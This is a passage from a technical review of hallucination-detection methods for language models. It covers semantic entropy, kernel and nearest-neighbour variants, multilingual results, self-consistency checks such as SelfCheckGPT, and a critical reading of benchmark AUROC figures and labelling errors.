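"1998" and "1 October 1998" belong in the second row. Semantic entropy treats them as complete disagreement, while the kernel score places them closer to paraphrases than to contradictions. Even perfect paraphrases have a kernel score above zero, so a threshold set for semantic entropy will not work for the kernel score. A very large t would also push the score towards zero for any answers that are linked at all. Nikitin and colleagues select t by checking where this collapse begins, and found this worked about as well as tuning it on separate questions.

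They also prove that semantic entropy is a special case of their measure. Suppose a cluster has m answers with total probability p, every entry between its members is p/m, and all entries between clusters are zero. Each cluster then contributes one non-zero eigenvalue, p, and the formula becomes ordinary semantic entropy.

Nikitin and colleagues compared the methods on 60 combinations of model and question set, and theirs performed best overall. For Llama 2 70B Chat, the average AUROC over five question sets rose from 0.70 with semantic entropy to 0.79 with the heat kernel. For Falcon 40B Instruct, it rose from 0.75 to 0.79, though it fell slightly on one of the five sets.

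Some of this gain may come from compensating for a weak judge. Nikitin and colleagues used DeBERTa as the judge for both methods. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 on the same five datasets and several of the same models, and reported averages between 0.78 and 0.81 for plain semantic entropy. The comparison is loose because the two papers used different models to grade the answers, but a better judge might provide much of the same gain as the kernel.

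Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, propose a simpler graded score, Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy:

SNNE = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp[f(aᵢ, aⱼ)/τ]

Here f is any measure of similarity between two answers and τ is a scale factor. For each answer, the software exponentiates its scaled similarity to each of the n answers, itself included, sums the results and takes the logarithm. It then averages these logarithms and reverses the sign, so the score is lower when answers have close neighbours. A small τ gives the nearest neighbours most of the weight. The score depends on both how much answers vary within what would have been a cluster and how far apart the clusters are.

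Discrete semantic entropy is a special case of this formula. If exp[f/τ] equals 1/n for two answers in the same cluster and zero otherwise, the inner sum is the cluster's share of the answers, and the average of its negative logarithm is the discrete score. Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on question answering, summarisation and translation, using six models of at most 13 billion parameters. They did not test the much larger models in commercial use.

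McCabe and colleagues exclude both graded scores from their list of semantic entropy estimators because neither explicitly estimates the entropy of a distribution over distinct meanings. This distinction matters little for a flag, which only has to rank answers, but the scores are not interchangeable with semantic entropy estimates.

Graded scores can recover some of the differences that a cut-off erases. Pawar and colleagues computed a von Neumann entropy from the same embedding similarities that they used for clustering. With GPT-5.4, the AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.75 on the financial summaries and from 0.50 to 0.77 on the cheques. Identical answers to each question would have given a graded score of zero too, so at least some of the apparent agreement came from the cut-off. But with GPT-4.1-mini, the AUROC on the summaries fell from 0.50 to 0.47. On the finance questions, where the error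 is often a single wrong date or amount, the AUROC with GPT-5.4 rose by only 0.03. A graded score still depends on the embedding, so it will change very little if a different digit hardly affects the embedding.

### Languages other than English

Most of these judges and tests were built around English. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) compared English with German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, using four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Low-resource languages have little text available for training, and models usually perform worse in them. The largest model correctly gave the capital of Irion County as Mertzon in English and German but named other places in Hindi and Bengali.

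The researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and grouped them with LaBSE, an embedding model designed to work across languages. Native speakers helped set the cut-off at 0.75. The table gives averages over the four models for three sets of factual questions.

| Language | Accuracy, capitals | AUROC, capitals | AUROC, countries | AUROC, official languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
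| German | 64% | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Hindi | 32% | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Bengali | 28% | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Urdu | 26% | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Datta and colleagues conclude that detection often declines several times less than accuracy. On capitals, accuracy in Hindi is 58% lower than in English, while the AUROC is only 17% lower. This comparison understates the detector's decline, because guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5 but an accuracy close to zero. The AUROC's margin over 0.5 falls from 0.21 to 0.09, a loss of 57%, about the same as the loss in accuracy. The other two sets support the conclusion better. The AUROC for countries keeps about three-quarters of its margin over chance in the three South Asian languages, and the AUROC for official languages hardly changes.

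The grading may also have made detection look worse than it was. Datta and colleagues marked an answer as correct only if it contained the exact text of the reference answer, but names can have several spellings in Hindi, Bengali or Urdu script. When they checked samples of the capitals questions by hand, this rule agreed with a human in 90% of cases in English but only 80% to 82% in the other languages, mostly because it rejected correct answers. If a model consistently gives a correct name in an unexpected spelling, its answer has low entropy but is marked wrong, which lowers the AUROC.

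The averages also hide large differences between models. On capitals in Urdu, semantic entropy scored 0.53 with the smallest model, barely above chance, and 0.69 with the largest, close to that model's 0.71 in English. An operator would need to test the flag with the model and language in use before relying on it.

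## Self-consistency checks for short and long answers

Semantic entropy is one of several self-consistency checks, which compare a model's answer with other answers sampled from the same model. The simplest check counts how many samples agree. Counting is easy when the answer is a number or a name. A paragraph can contain both true and false claims, so the software has to split it into separate claims first.

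### Majority voting and the agreement rate

Researchers first counted matching answers to improve accuracy, not to flag errors. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its intermediate steps before giving a final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains of thought for each question and took the most common final answer. In their example, a word problem about selling eggs, two chains reach $18 by different routes and a third makes a mistake, so the method selects $18. They expected this to work because correct chains should end at the same answer more often than faulty ones do.

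Voting raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4% with PaLM-540B, a large Google model. The gain was much smaller for UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model whose accuracy rose from 4.1% to 7.3%. Voting helps only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the length-normalised probability of its chain. This gave 74.1% on GSM8K, almost the same as counting votes equally, because the model assigned similar probabilities to all its chains. The probability of a single chain therefore added almost no information beyond how often an answer appeared.

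The winning answer's share of the votes can also serve as a confidence score. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, trace this use to the work on majority voting and to the 2024 SimpleQA paper, which grouped answers by matching their text. Grouping answers by meaning instead gives an agreement rate based on the same clusters as semantic entropy.

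An operator can calculate the agreement rate for the most common answer or for the answer the user sees. In the 6, 3 and 1 split on sotorasib, the rate for the displayed answer is 0.6 if the user sees G12C and 0.3 if the user sees G12D. Unlike semantic entropy, this rate helps a reviewer judge the particular answer displayed.

The agreement rate ignores how the remaining answers are distributed, which can greatly affect the entropy:

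| Split of ten answers | Agreement rate | Discrete semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 6-4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 6-1-1-1-1 | 0.6 | 1.23 |
| 5-5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The 6-4 and 6-1-1-1-1 splits have the same agreement rate, but the entropy of the second is nearly twice as high. The two measures can also rank questions in opposite orders. If questions with the lowest agreement are reviewed first, the 5-5 question comes before the 6-1-1-1-1 question, but if those with the highest entropy are reviewed first, it comes after. The better order depends on whether errors more often occur with one common alternative answer or several rare ones. An operator can find this out only by grading answers.

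Ten samples also give a rough estimate of the agreement rate. If a model gives a certain answer 60% of the time, that answer will appear four to eight times in about 90% of ten-sample sets. A small difference in agreement between two questions may therefore be due to chance.

### When agreement tracks accuracy

An agreement rate gives the chance that the most common answer is right only if the rate is calibrated. For example, among questions with 70% agreement, the most common answer should be right 70% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues call this semantic calibration when the software groups answers by meaning instead of wording.

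A calibrated score does not necessarily separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model has 60% agreement on every question and its most common answer is right on 60% of them. The agreement score is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it is the same for every question.

The researchers' theory applies to base models, which have learned only to predict the next token in ordinary text. Their training minimises cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model gives its leading answer a probability of 0.7 on a group of questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability to 0.6 and scaling up the alternatives would reduce the loss per question by

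0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.023

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss. They then assume that training has already made any improvement that is easy to learn. This assumption is plausible because training searches for such improvements, but they have only partial proofs.

To make "Paris" less likely in every phrasing, a model has to change its probabilities from the first token onwards. This means it has to estimate, before writing anything, how often it will answer Paris. The adjustment is easy to learn when the model can easily learn to predict its own spread of answers from the question alone. The theory therefore predicts calibration in those cases, whether or not the model can predict which answer is correct.

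That condition probably holds for a question about the capital of France, but it is less likely to hold for a hard maths problem, where the final answer depends on working the model has not yet written. The theory also gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or preference training, which do not minimise cross-entropy loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers at temperature 1 to each question in two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for maths only, with a chain of thought. In the table below, "overconfident" means that accuracy was lower than the agreement rate, and "underconfident" means that it was higher.

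| Type of model | Direct answers | Chain of thought on maths |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Well calibrated in nearly every experiment | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on harder problems |

Size made little difference to the calibration of base models that answered directly. Even those with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, which is possible because a model that is often wrong can also give widely varying answers. The kind of later training mattered more. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and a version trained on example responses were better calibrated than one that had also been through preference training.

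The underconfidence on GSM8K fits the reasoning behind majority voting. When base models used a chain of thought, their most common answer was nearly always right, but it often won by a small margin because the faulty chains led to different answers. Sending every answer with less than 70% agreement to a reviewer would therefore produce many false alarms. On the harder problems, where instruction-tuned models were overconfident, the same threshold would let more errors through.

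The researchers tested the theory more directly by training a small add-on for each of five base models to predict the spread of that model's final answers to GSM8K questions from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted the spread well, the model was usually well calibrated. Both prediction and calibration were poor for chain-of-thought answers, as the theory implies, and for full-sentence answers from the smallest model. These results support the theory, but the test covered only 15 combinations of model and answer style on one set of questions.

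The favourable result for base models does not cover the instruction-tuned models that most people use, often with a chain of thought. Agreement may still rank these models' answers usefully, even where it is a poor estimate of the chance of being right. Lowering the sampling temperature raises the agreement rate without making the leading answer any more likely to be true. Nakkiran and colleagues also expect their theory to fail on questions chosen to elicit common misconceptions, because such questions are not typical of the training text.

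### Checking a passage sentence by sentence

One agreement rate for a whole biography would be of little use. Two sampled biographies will rarely match in every detail, and a single score would not help the reviewer find the false sentence. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, instead score each sentence by how well other samples support it:

1. The model writes the main passage at temperature 0.
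2. The software gives the model the same prompt again and samples 20 more passages at temperature 1.
3. It compares each sentence of the main passage with each sampled passage and records a score, usually from 0 for supported to 1 for unsupported.
4. It averages the scores for each sentence. The average over all the sentences gives a score for the whole passage.

The researchers tried five ways of making the comparison. In the most direct, they gave a language model a sampled passage and a sentence and asked, "Is the sentence supported by the context above?" Yes counts as 0, no as 1 and anything else as 0.5. If the model answers yes for 14 passages, no for five and something unclear for one, the sentence's score is 5.5/20, or about 0.28.

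Another method uses DeBERTa to estimate whether the sampled passage contradicts the sentence. It discards the "neutral" label and rescales the probabilities of the other two to add up to 1, which can exaggerate weak evidence. If DeBERTa gives probabilities of 0.90 for neutral, 0.06 for contradiction and 0.04 for entailment, the score is 0.6, even though the passage probably neither supports nor contradicts the sentence.

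The other three methods are less direct. One generates multiple-choice questions about the sentence and checks whether the main passage and the samples lead to the same answers. Another uses BERTScore, a measure of text similarity, to compare the sentence with the closest sentence in each sample. The third, which needs the least computation, counts words across all the passages and scores the sentence by its rarest word, assuming that a name or date that hardly appears elsewhere is probably invented.

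For the test, GPT-3 wrote Wikipedia-style passages about 238 subjects, mostly people, from the WikiBio dataset. Human annotators labelled the passages' 1,908 sentences and found 27% accurate, 33% partly wrong and 40% entirely wrong. Two annotators labelled 201 of the sentences. They agreed fairly well on whether a sentence contained an error but less well on how serious it was, and the researchers used the harsher label when the two annotators disagreed.

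The results use the area under the precision–recall curve. For false sentences, precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, and recall is the share of false sentences that are flagged. A perfect score is 100%. The chance level equals the share of sentences in the category, which is 73% for false sentences and 27% for accurate ones. The last column gives the correlation between passage scores and human ratings.

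| Method | Finding false sentences | Finding accurate sentences | Correlation for whole passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 73.0% | 27.0% | – |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| BERTScore | 82.0% | 44.2% | 0.58 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 84.3% | 48.1% | 0.61 |
| Rarest word | 85.6% | 58.5% | 0.65 |
| DeBERTa | 92.5% | 66.1% | 0.74 |
| Prompted model | 93.4% | 67.1% | 0.78 |

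Prompting worked best, but it needs a separate judgement for every pair of sentence and sample, or about 160 for an average passage of eight sentences. Manakul and colleagues suggest that DeBERTa may be the most practical choice because it performs almost as well with less computation. Fewer samples may also be enough, since the prompted method's correlation fell only from 0.78 to 0.76 when they used four samples instead of 20.

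The score of 93.4% is less impressive than it looks because nearly three-quarters of the sentences were false. In a harder test, the researchers excluded passages that were entirely invented and looked only for seriously wrong sentences in the rest. The prompted method scored 53.2%, compared with a chance level of 29.7%. This result is a better guide to how the method would perform on a newer model's biographies, which may contain a few errors among many true statements.

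The method can also penalise a true sentence for being unusual. If most of the sampled biographies leave out a person's first job, a prompted judge will probably mark a sentence about it as unsupported. The correlation for the prompted method rose from 0.78 to 0.86 when Manakul and colleagues replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, which suggests that samples from the same model are a useful but imperfect substitute for a source.

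### From biographies to mathematics

*SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026) tested newer versions of these checks on the same biographies and on competition maths. With GPT-4o as the prompted judge, the score for finding accurate sentences in the biographies rose from 67.1% in the 2023 study to 75.0%. The score for finding false sentences hardly changed, at 94.1%.

For the maths test, GPT-4o wrote five solutions to each of 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students. For each problem, the researchers picked one solution at random to grade and used the other four for comparison. They scored each solution as a whole because maths is hard to divide into sentences. Of the graded solutions, 137 were fully correct, so the chance levels are 86.3% for finding flawed solutions and 13.7% for finding correct ones.

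| Method | Finding flawed solutions | Finding correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 86.3% | 13.7% |
| Rarest word | 85.7% | 14.9% |
| DeBERTa | 87.6% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 93.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4o as judge, with chain of thought | 94.9% | 30.6% |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 95.7% | 57.0% |

Muhammed and colleagues conclude that the checks detect wrong solutions well but struggle to recognise correct ones. The first claim is too generous, because ranking the solutions at random would score 86.3% on finding flawed ones. The rarest-word method did no better than chance, and DeBERTa did barely better. The prompted judges did beat chance, but by less than a score of about 95% suggests.

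The same problem affects the detectors that the researchers trained specifically for maths. One of them, trained on labelled reasoning steps, had an F1 score of 0.93 for flawed solutions (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1). It got this score by flagging almost every solution, correct or flawed, so a reviewer would gain nothing from it.

The difficulty of the problems may explain part of the failure. GPT-4o reached the right final answer in only about 18% of the graded solutions, so a correct solution would often have been compared with several wrong ones. Low agreement is then a sign of the model's general weakness on the problem and can't be used to identify the graded solution as correct. The solutions are also long, and two can share most of their reasoning but reach different answers. Comparing only the final answers, as in majority voting, would avoid this second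 issue.

GPT-3.5's large lead over GPT-4o is harder to explain. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to help label the solutions by matching them to the reference answers, which may have favoured it as a judge. Human annotators checked the labels, so any advantage may be small. The models are also well behind current ones, and a model that solves most AIME problems would produce a very different mix of samples.

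### Checking a passage claim by claim

A sentence can combine a correct birthplace with an invented birth date, and a single score for the sentence can't show which is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues therefore apply semantic entropy to individual claims. They don't simply regenerate each sentence, because the model may write about a person's family in one sample and their profession in the next. This difference would look like uncertainty about the facts when only the order of topics had changed.

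Their method turns each claim into short questions that the model can answer again:

1. A language model splits the passage into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer, without giving away the specific fact.
3. The original model sees the passage up to that point and gives three new short answers to each question.
4. For each question, the software groups the three new answers and the original claim by meaning and calculates their discrete semantic entropy.
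5. It averages the six entropies to get a score for the claim.

With four items to group, a question can have only five scores: 0 if all four agree, 0.56 for a 3-1 split, 0.69 for 2-2, 1.04 for 2-1-1 and 1.39 if all four differ. Suppose a biography claims that a chemist studied in Leeds. If two of the six questions about this claim produce full agreement, two produce 3-1 splits, one produces a 2-1-1 split and one produces four different answers, the average score is 0.59.

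Using several questions makes the score less dependent on any one of them, but a poorly targeted question can still make a true claim look doubtful. If the software asks "What did she do in her twenties?", the model could truthfully mention a degree, a job or a marriage. Farquhar and colleagues identify writing well-targeted questions as the main source of errors in the procedure. They agreed with every automatic division of the text into claims.

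The original claim is included in each group partly to detect questions that the model has misread. But the entropy does not show which answer differs from the others. If all three new answers name Manchester and the original claim names Leeds, the split is 3-1. If two new answers name Leeds and one names Manchester, the split is also 3-1, so both cases have an entropy of 0.56. The first case is clearly worse for the claim. An operator could distinguish them by also recording how many new answers match the claim, which is zero out of three in the first case and two out of three in the second.

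To test the method, the researchers asked GPT-4 for biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They checked the 150 claims in the biographies by hand and found that 45 were false. They compared semantic entropy with two other methods, one of which simply asked GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true. They call this a "self-check" baseline, but it does not compare passages and is not SelfCheckGPT, so the experiment does not show whether semantic entropy or SelfCheckGPT is better at checking passages.

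The other baseline was a version of P(True), a method in which a model judges its own answer after seeing alternatives. GPT-4 received each question, the regenerated answers and the original claim, and said whether the claim was true. The researchers asked ten times and used the share of yes replies as the score.

Semantic entropy had the highest AUROC and the highest average rejection accuracy across all thresholds. It also left the most accurate set of claims when the system withheld less than 20% of them. Beyond that point, P(True) was slightly more accurate. Before any were withheld, 70% of the 150 claims were true. Even a perfect ranking that withheld 20%, or 30 claims, would leave 15 false claims among the other 120, for an accuracy of 87.5%.

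The test is too small for a narrow lead to show that P(True) is generally better when a reviewer can check more claims. With 120 claims left, one more false claim changes the accuracy by less than a percentage point, and claims about the same person may be right or wrong together. The result still suggests trying both scores, since P(True) reuses the answers collected for the entropy calculation and needs only some extra yes-or-no replies.

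## How well the scores pick out wrong answers

In the *Nature* paper's main experiment, semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer above a right one 79% of the time. In two benchmarks from 2026, it did so between 53% and 62% of the time. The studies used different tasks, models, grouping methods and labels, which explains at least part of the gap.

### The *Nature* experiment

Farquhar and colleagues used five sets of questions: TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ, NQ-Open (real queries to Google Search) and SVAMP (primary-school maths word problems). They drew 400 test questions from each set, and another 400 for the methods that need training. The six models were Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. That makes 30 combinations of model and question set, and 12,000 test answers. They used GPT-4 to grade each answer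 on whether it meant the same as the reference answer.

| Method | What it uses | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten sampled answers, grouped by meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model's verdict on its own answer | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Probabilities of the sampled answers, without grouping | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's hidden states | 0.687 |

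Naive entropy is the closest comparison because it uses the same kind of samples and leaves out only the grouping by meaning. The difference of 0.10 is therefore a fair estimate of what that grouping contributed.

For P(True), the model receives a list of sampled answers followed by its most likely answer, and labels the most likely one "(a) True" or "(b) False". The score is the probability it gives to "a". The prompt also includes up to 20 graded examples to help the model judge. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest it might become more competitive for very capable models.

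Embedding regression trains a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict from the model's hidden state whether an answer is right. The hidden state is a long list of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. The classifier performed worse when the researchers tested it on a different question set from the one they trained it on. Semantic entropy beat it on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. Performance on unfamiliar questions matters in practice because users' questions rarely match the ones an operator has graded.

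Semantic entropy's average hardly varied with model family or size. The researchers give no standard errors for the averages, arguing that consistency across question sets is a better guide to reliability.

An AUROC of 0.79 still leaves many errors undetected. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 20% of the right answers would catch about 62% of the wrong ones. At an AUROC of 0.69 it would catch 44%, and at 0.60, 31%. These percentages are approximate because real entropy scores do not follow bell curves; every single-cluster case scores exactly zero.

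The researchers also calculated rejection accuracy at every cut-off and took the area under the curve, which they call AURAC. Semantic entropy again had the highest average. But AURAC depends heavily on how often the model is right. If a model gets a fraction a of its answers right, withholding answers at random gives an AURAC of a, and a perfect ranking gives a(1 − ln a). A model that is right 60% of the time can reach at most 0.91, while one that is right 90% of the time gets 0.90 from random withholding. AURAC is therefore useful for comparing methods on the same answers, but not for comparing models.

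### What the result implies about confabulations

Farquhar and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations, because GPT-4's grades count every kind of error. AUROC is an average over wrong answers, so if a share q of them are confabulations,

AUROC = q × A₁ + (1 − q) × A₂

where A₁ is the AUROC for confabulations and A₂ is the AUROC for other errors, both measured against the same right answers. Suppose a fifth of the errors are answers that the model repeats in every sample. Their entropy is zero, so at best they tie with right answers, and A₂ is at most 0.5. The AUROC for the remaining errors must then be at least (0.79 − 0.2 × 0.5)/0.8 = 0.86.

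The inference holds if the labels are sound, but it is partly true by definition, because semantic entropy measures the variation that defines a confabulation. The bound also applies only to the models and questions in the experiment, so it does not guarantee 0.79 elsewhere.

The researchers also infer that confabulations are a main type of error. They reason that a classifier trained on hidden states can detect other kinds of error too, so if semantic entropy still beats it, confabulations must be common. This argument is weak because the classifier could have performed worse for other reasons, such as having only 400 training examples for hidden states with thousands of numbers each. In one of the 2026 benchmarks, other trained classifiers easily beat semantic entropy, which by the same reasoning would suggest that confabulations are not so common.

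The AUROC itself is better evidence. It is an average over the wrong answers, in which those from single-cluster questions contribute at most 0.5 each and the others at most 1. An average of 0.79 therefore requires at least 58% of the wrong answers to come from questions with more than one meaning cluster (0.58 × 1 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.79). Some of those clusters may be false splits, but the figure makes it likely that varying answers accompanied most of the errors in this experiment.

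SQuAD questions normally come with a passage that contains the answer, but the researchers withheld all source passages to make the models confabulate. With the passages, the models were right too often for a meaningful study. A system that answers from supplied documents will make a different mix of errors, including misreading a passage.

The six models are also all from 2023, and newer ones may make different mistakes. Pawar and colleagues, for instance, found near-chance scores with GPT-5.4 on four of their seven question sets.

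### A broader benchmark

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors, one of them in two versions, on 17 datasets. The datasets cover question answering, summarisation, maths, computer code, the use of software tools and reading comprehension in several languages. Four newer open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, wrote the answers. Methods that need samples all used the same five samples, drawn at temperature 1. The table gives the average AUROC over all the datasets for semantic entropy and five other methods.

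| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Perplexity | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| MIND | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Semantic entropy ranked between 13th and 16th out of 17 on every model. Perplexity ranked higher each time and needs only one answer. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is high when the model assigned low probability to its own words. In self-evaluation, the model judges whether its answer is correct. SAPLMA and MIND are small neural networks trained on hidden states.

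The trained methods had an important advantage because they had already learned from labelled answers to similar questions. Li and colleagues used 60% of each dataset for training and 20% for testing. They even gave labels to MIND, which was designed to work without them. The results are relevant to an operator who can grade many answers from the system in use. They do not contradict the *Nature* finding that a trained classifier gets worse on unfamiliar questions.

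Semantic entropy did no better with a larger model. Li and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B on seven of the datasets, where semantic entropy averaged 0.62 and MIND averaged 0.80.

Some of the difference from the *Nature* result is due to the task. The next table gives the range of AUROCs across the four smaller models on four of the datasets. TruthfulQA contains questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions.

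| Dataset | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | MIND |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.71–0.79 | 0.83–0.92 | 0.86–0.90 |
| SQuAD, with passages | 0.58–0.64 | 0.61–0.71 | 0.80–0.86 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.54–0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.75–0.81 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.55 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.71–0.79 |

Semantic entropy did best on TriviaQA, the task closest to the *Nature* experiment, reaching 0.79 with Llama 3.2 3B. It did much worse on SQuAD, where the models had the source passages. This version of SQuAD includes questions that can't be answered from those passages. The low scores on TruthfulQA are unsurprising, since models tend to repeat misconceptions.

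SelfCheckGPT used the same five answers and the same entailment model as semantic entropy, yet its average was higher on all four models. Lexical similarity, which only compares wording, also had a higher average on all four using the same samples. The task can't explain these differences. The samples evidently contained useful disagreement that the semantic entropy score didn't capture, and the grouping step is a likely cause, although grouping by meaning had improved the ranking in the *Nature* experiment.

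Li and colleagues grouped the answers with RoBERTa, a small entailment model, because DeBERTa was incompatible with their software. The *Nature* question-answering experiments used GPT-3.5 and included the question in every comparison, but Li and colleagues mention only the sampled answers when describing their procedure. Leaving out the question could be a serious problem for multiple-choice questions, where the model answers with a letter. "B" neither entails nor contradicts "C" unless the comparison includes the text of the options. The researchers replaced each letter with the option's text for SelfCheckGPT, but they do not describe doing so for semantic entropy.

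Long solutions to maths problems are hard to cluster by meaning, because two solutions can reach the same number by different steps, so that neither text entails the other. If nearly every solution gets its own cluster, right and wrong answers have similar scores. In the *Nature* experiment, the models answered maths problems in one sentence, which made the final answers much easier to compare.

The weighting may also have hidden some disagreement. The software converts each sampled answer's log-probability into a share of the total. If these log-probabilities are sums over all the tokens, as the description suggests, one answer can take almost all the weight. Suppose five long solutions give different results and have log-probabilities of −30, −35, −40, −45 and −50. Counting them equally gives an entropy of 1.61 nats, the maximum for five answers. Weighting them gives the first solution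 a share of 0.993 and reduces the entropy to 0.04 nats.

Weighting is probably not the whole explanation. For Qwen3 8B, perplexity and a score that should use the probabilities of all five samples have identical AUROCs on 13 of the 17 datasets, including GSM8K. This suggests that the sample probabilities were missing and the software used its fallback rules, under which semantic entropy counts every answer equally. Semantic entropy's AUROC on GSM8K was still only 0.55.

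Even these low figures may overstate how well the scores would work in practice. Li and colleagues chose the direction of each score after seeing the labels, so an AUROC of 0.45 would become 0.55. An operator has to decide in advance that high entropy is a warning. Choosing the direction afterwards inflates AUROC most on small datasets. The test of Llama 3.2 3B on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, had only 33 answers, and an uninformative score would average almost 0.6 there under this rule.

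The benchmark is therefore better evidence about one implementation than about the limits of semantic entropy. It is still a useful warning, because an operator who uses a standard entailment model on long answers could easily get similar results.

### A reversed score on small models

The lowest result comes from *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), which tested four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each model answered 50 questions from TruthfulQA, 50 from Natural Questions (based on Google queries) and 50 from ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice school science questions). Across the 600 answers, self-evaluation had an AUROC of 0.688, a self-consistency check 0.638, and semantic entropy 0.527.

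Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.473, which rose to 0.527 only after Cherif reversed the score. Right answers therefore had slightly higher entropy than wrong ones. Cherif attributes this to small models repeating common misconceptions when they are wrong but varying their phrasing when they are right.

There are several reasons to doubt this explanation. If the grouping works, varied phrasing should not increase semantic entropy, so an increase would suggest that answers with the same meaning were wrongly split into separate groups. On TruthfulQA, where misconceptions should be most common, the reversed score had an AUROC of 0.45, so the original score pointed in the right direction. The overall reversal may also be due to chance. With about 340 wrong and 260 right answers, the AUROC of an uninformative score has a standard error of at least 0.02, and 0.473 is just over one standard error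 below 0.5.

Combining the three question sets creates a further problem, because the share of wrong answers was 93% on TruthfulQA, 74% on Natural Questions and 2.5% on ARC-Challenge. A detector that scored each answer only by the error rate of its question set would have an AUROC of 0.91, far above any of the real methods, even though it could not distinguish between two answers from the same set. Differences between the methods' overall scores may therefore reflect how they respond to each question format.

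Self-consistency scored 0.93 on ARC-Challenge, but only five of the 200 answers there were wrong. That 97.5% accuracy is surprisingly high for models this small. Cherif mentions automatic labels based on matching reference answers, and a rule that accepted the right option letter anywhere in a response could produce that figure.

It is also unclear what the winning method, self-evaluation, measured. Cherif defines it as the model rating its own claims, but elsewhere attributes its success to embedding similarity between responses. The experiment gives little reason to reverse the score for other models, but it shows why an operator should check on graded answers whether high or low scores indicate errors.

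### Errors in the labels and the effect of answer length

All these AUROCs depend on automatic labels, which are sometimes wrong. Suppose a share a of the answers labelled wrong are really right, and a share b of those labelled right are really wrong. If these mistakes are unrelated to the detector's score, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If 10% of the answers labelled wrong are actually right, and 10% of those labelled right are actually wrong, a true AUROC of 0.79 would be measured as 0.73. Random labelling errors make every detector look worse and shrink the measured differences between detectors.

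A detector can look better than it is if errors in labelling answers as right or wrong are related to its scores. Many researchers have labelled answers using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference, in order but with gaps allowed. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29. With a cut-off of 0.3, the second answer is labelled wrong because of its length. A detector that gives longer answers higher hallucination scores would then seem to have found an error.

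*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE with human judgements and with a language model as the grader. When the language model replaced ROUGE, the measured performance of perplexity fell by up to 45.9%. That of EigenScore, which measures how much the hidden states of sampled answers vary, fell by up to 30.4%. Simple statistics such as the mean and standard deviation of answer length performed as well as or better than more complicated detectors, including semantic entropy.

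Farquhar and colleagues avoided the problem with ROUGE in their *Nature* paper. Word overlap fails for sentence-length answers, so they graded those with GPT-4 and checked its decisions against human judgement. They used an overlap score only in a separate experiment with short phrases. But they did not use answer length as a baseline, so their comparison doesn't show how much semantic entropy adds beyond length.

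A longer answer contains more details that can differ between samples and more claims that can be false, so length can affect both entropy and correctness without any labelling error. Length is then a real warning sign that is easy to measure. It is misleading only if the grader rejects correct answers because they are long, or if the link between length and error disappears when users ask different questions.

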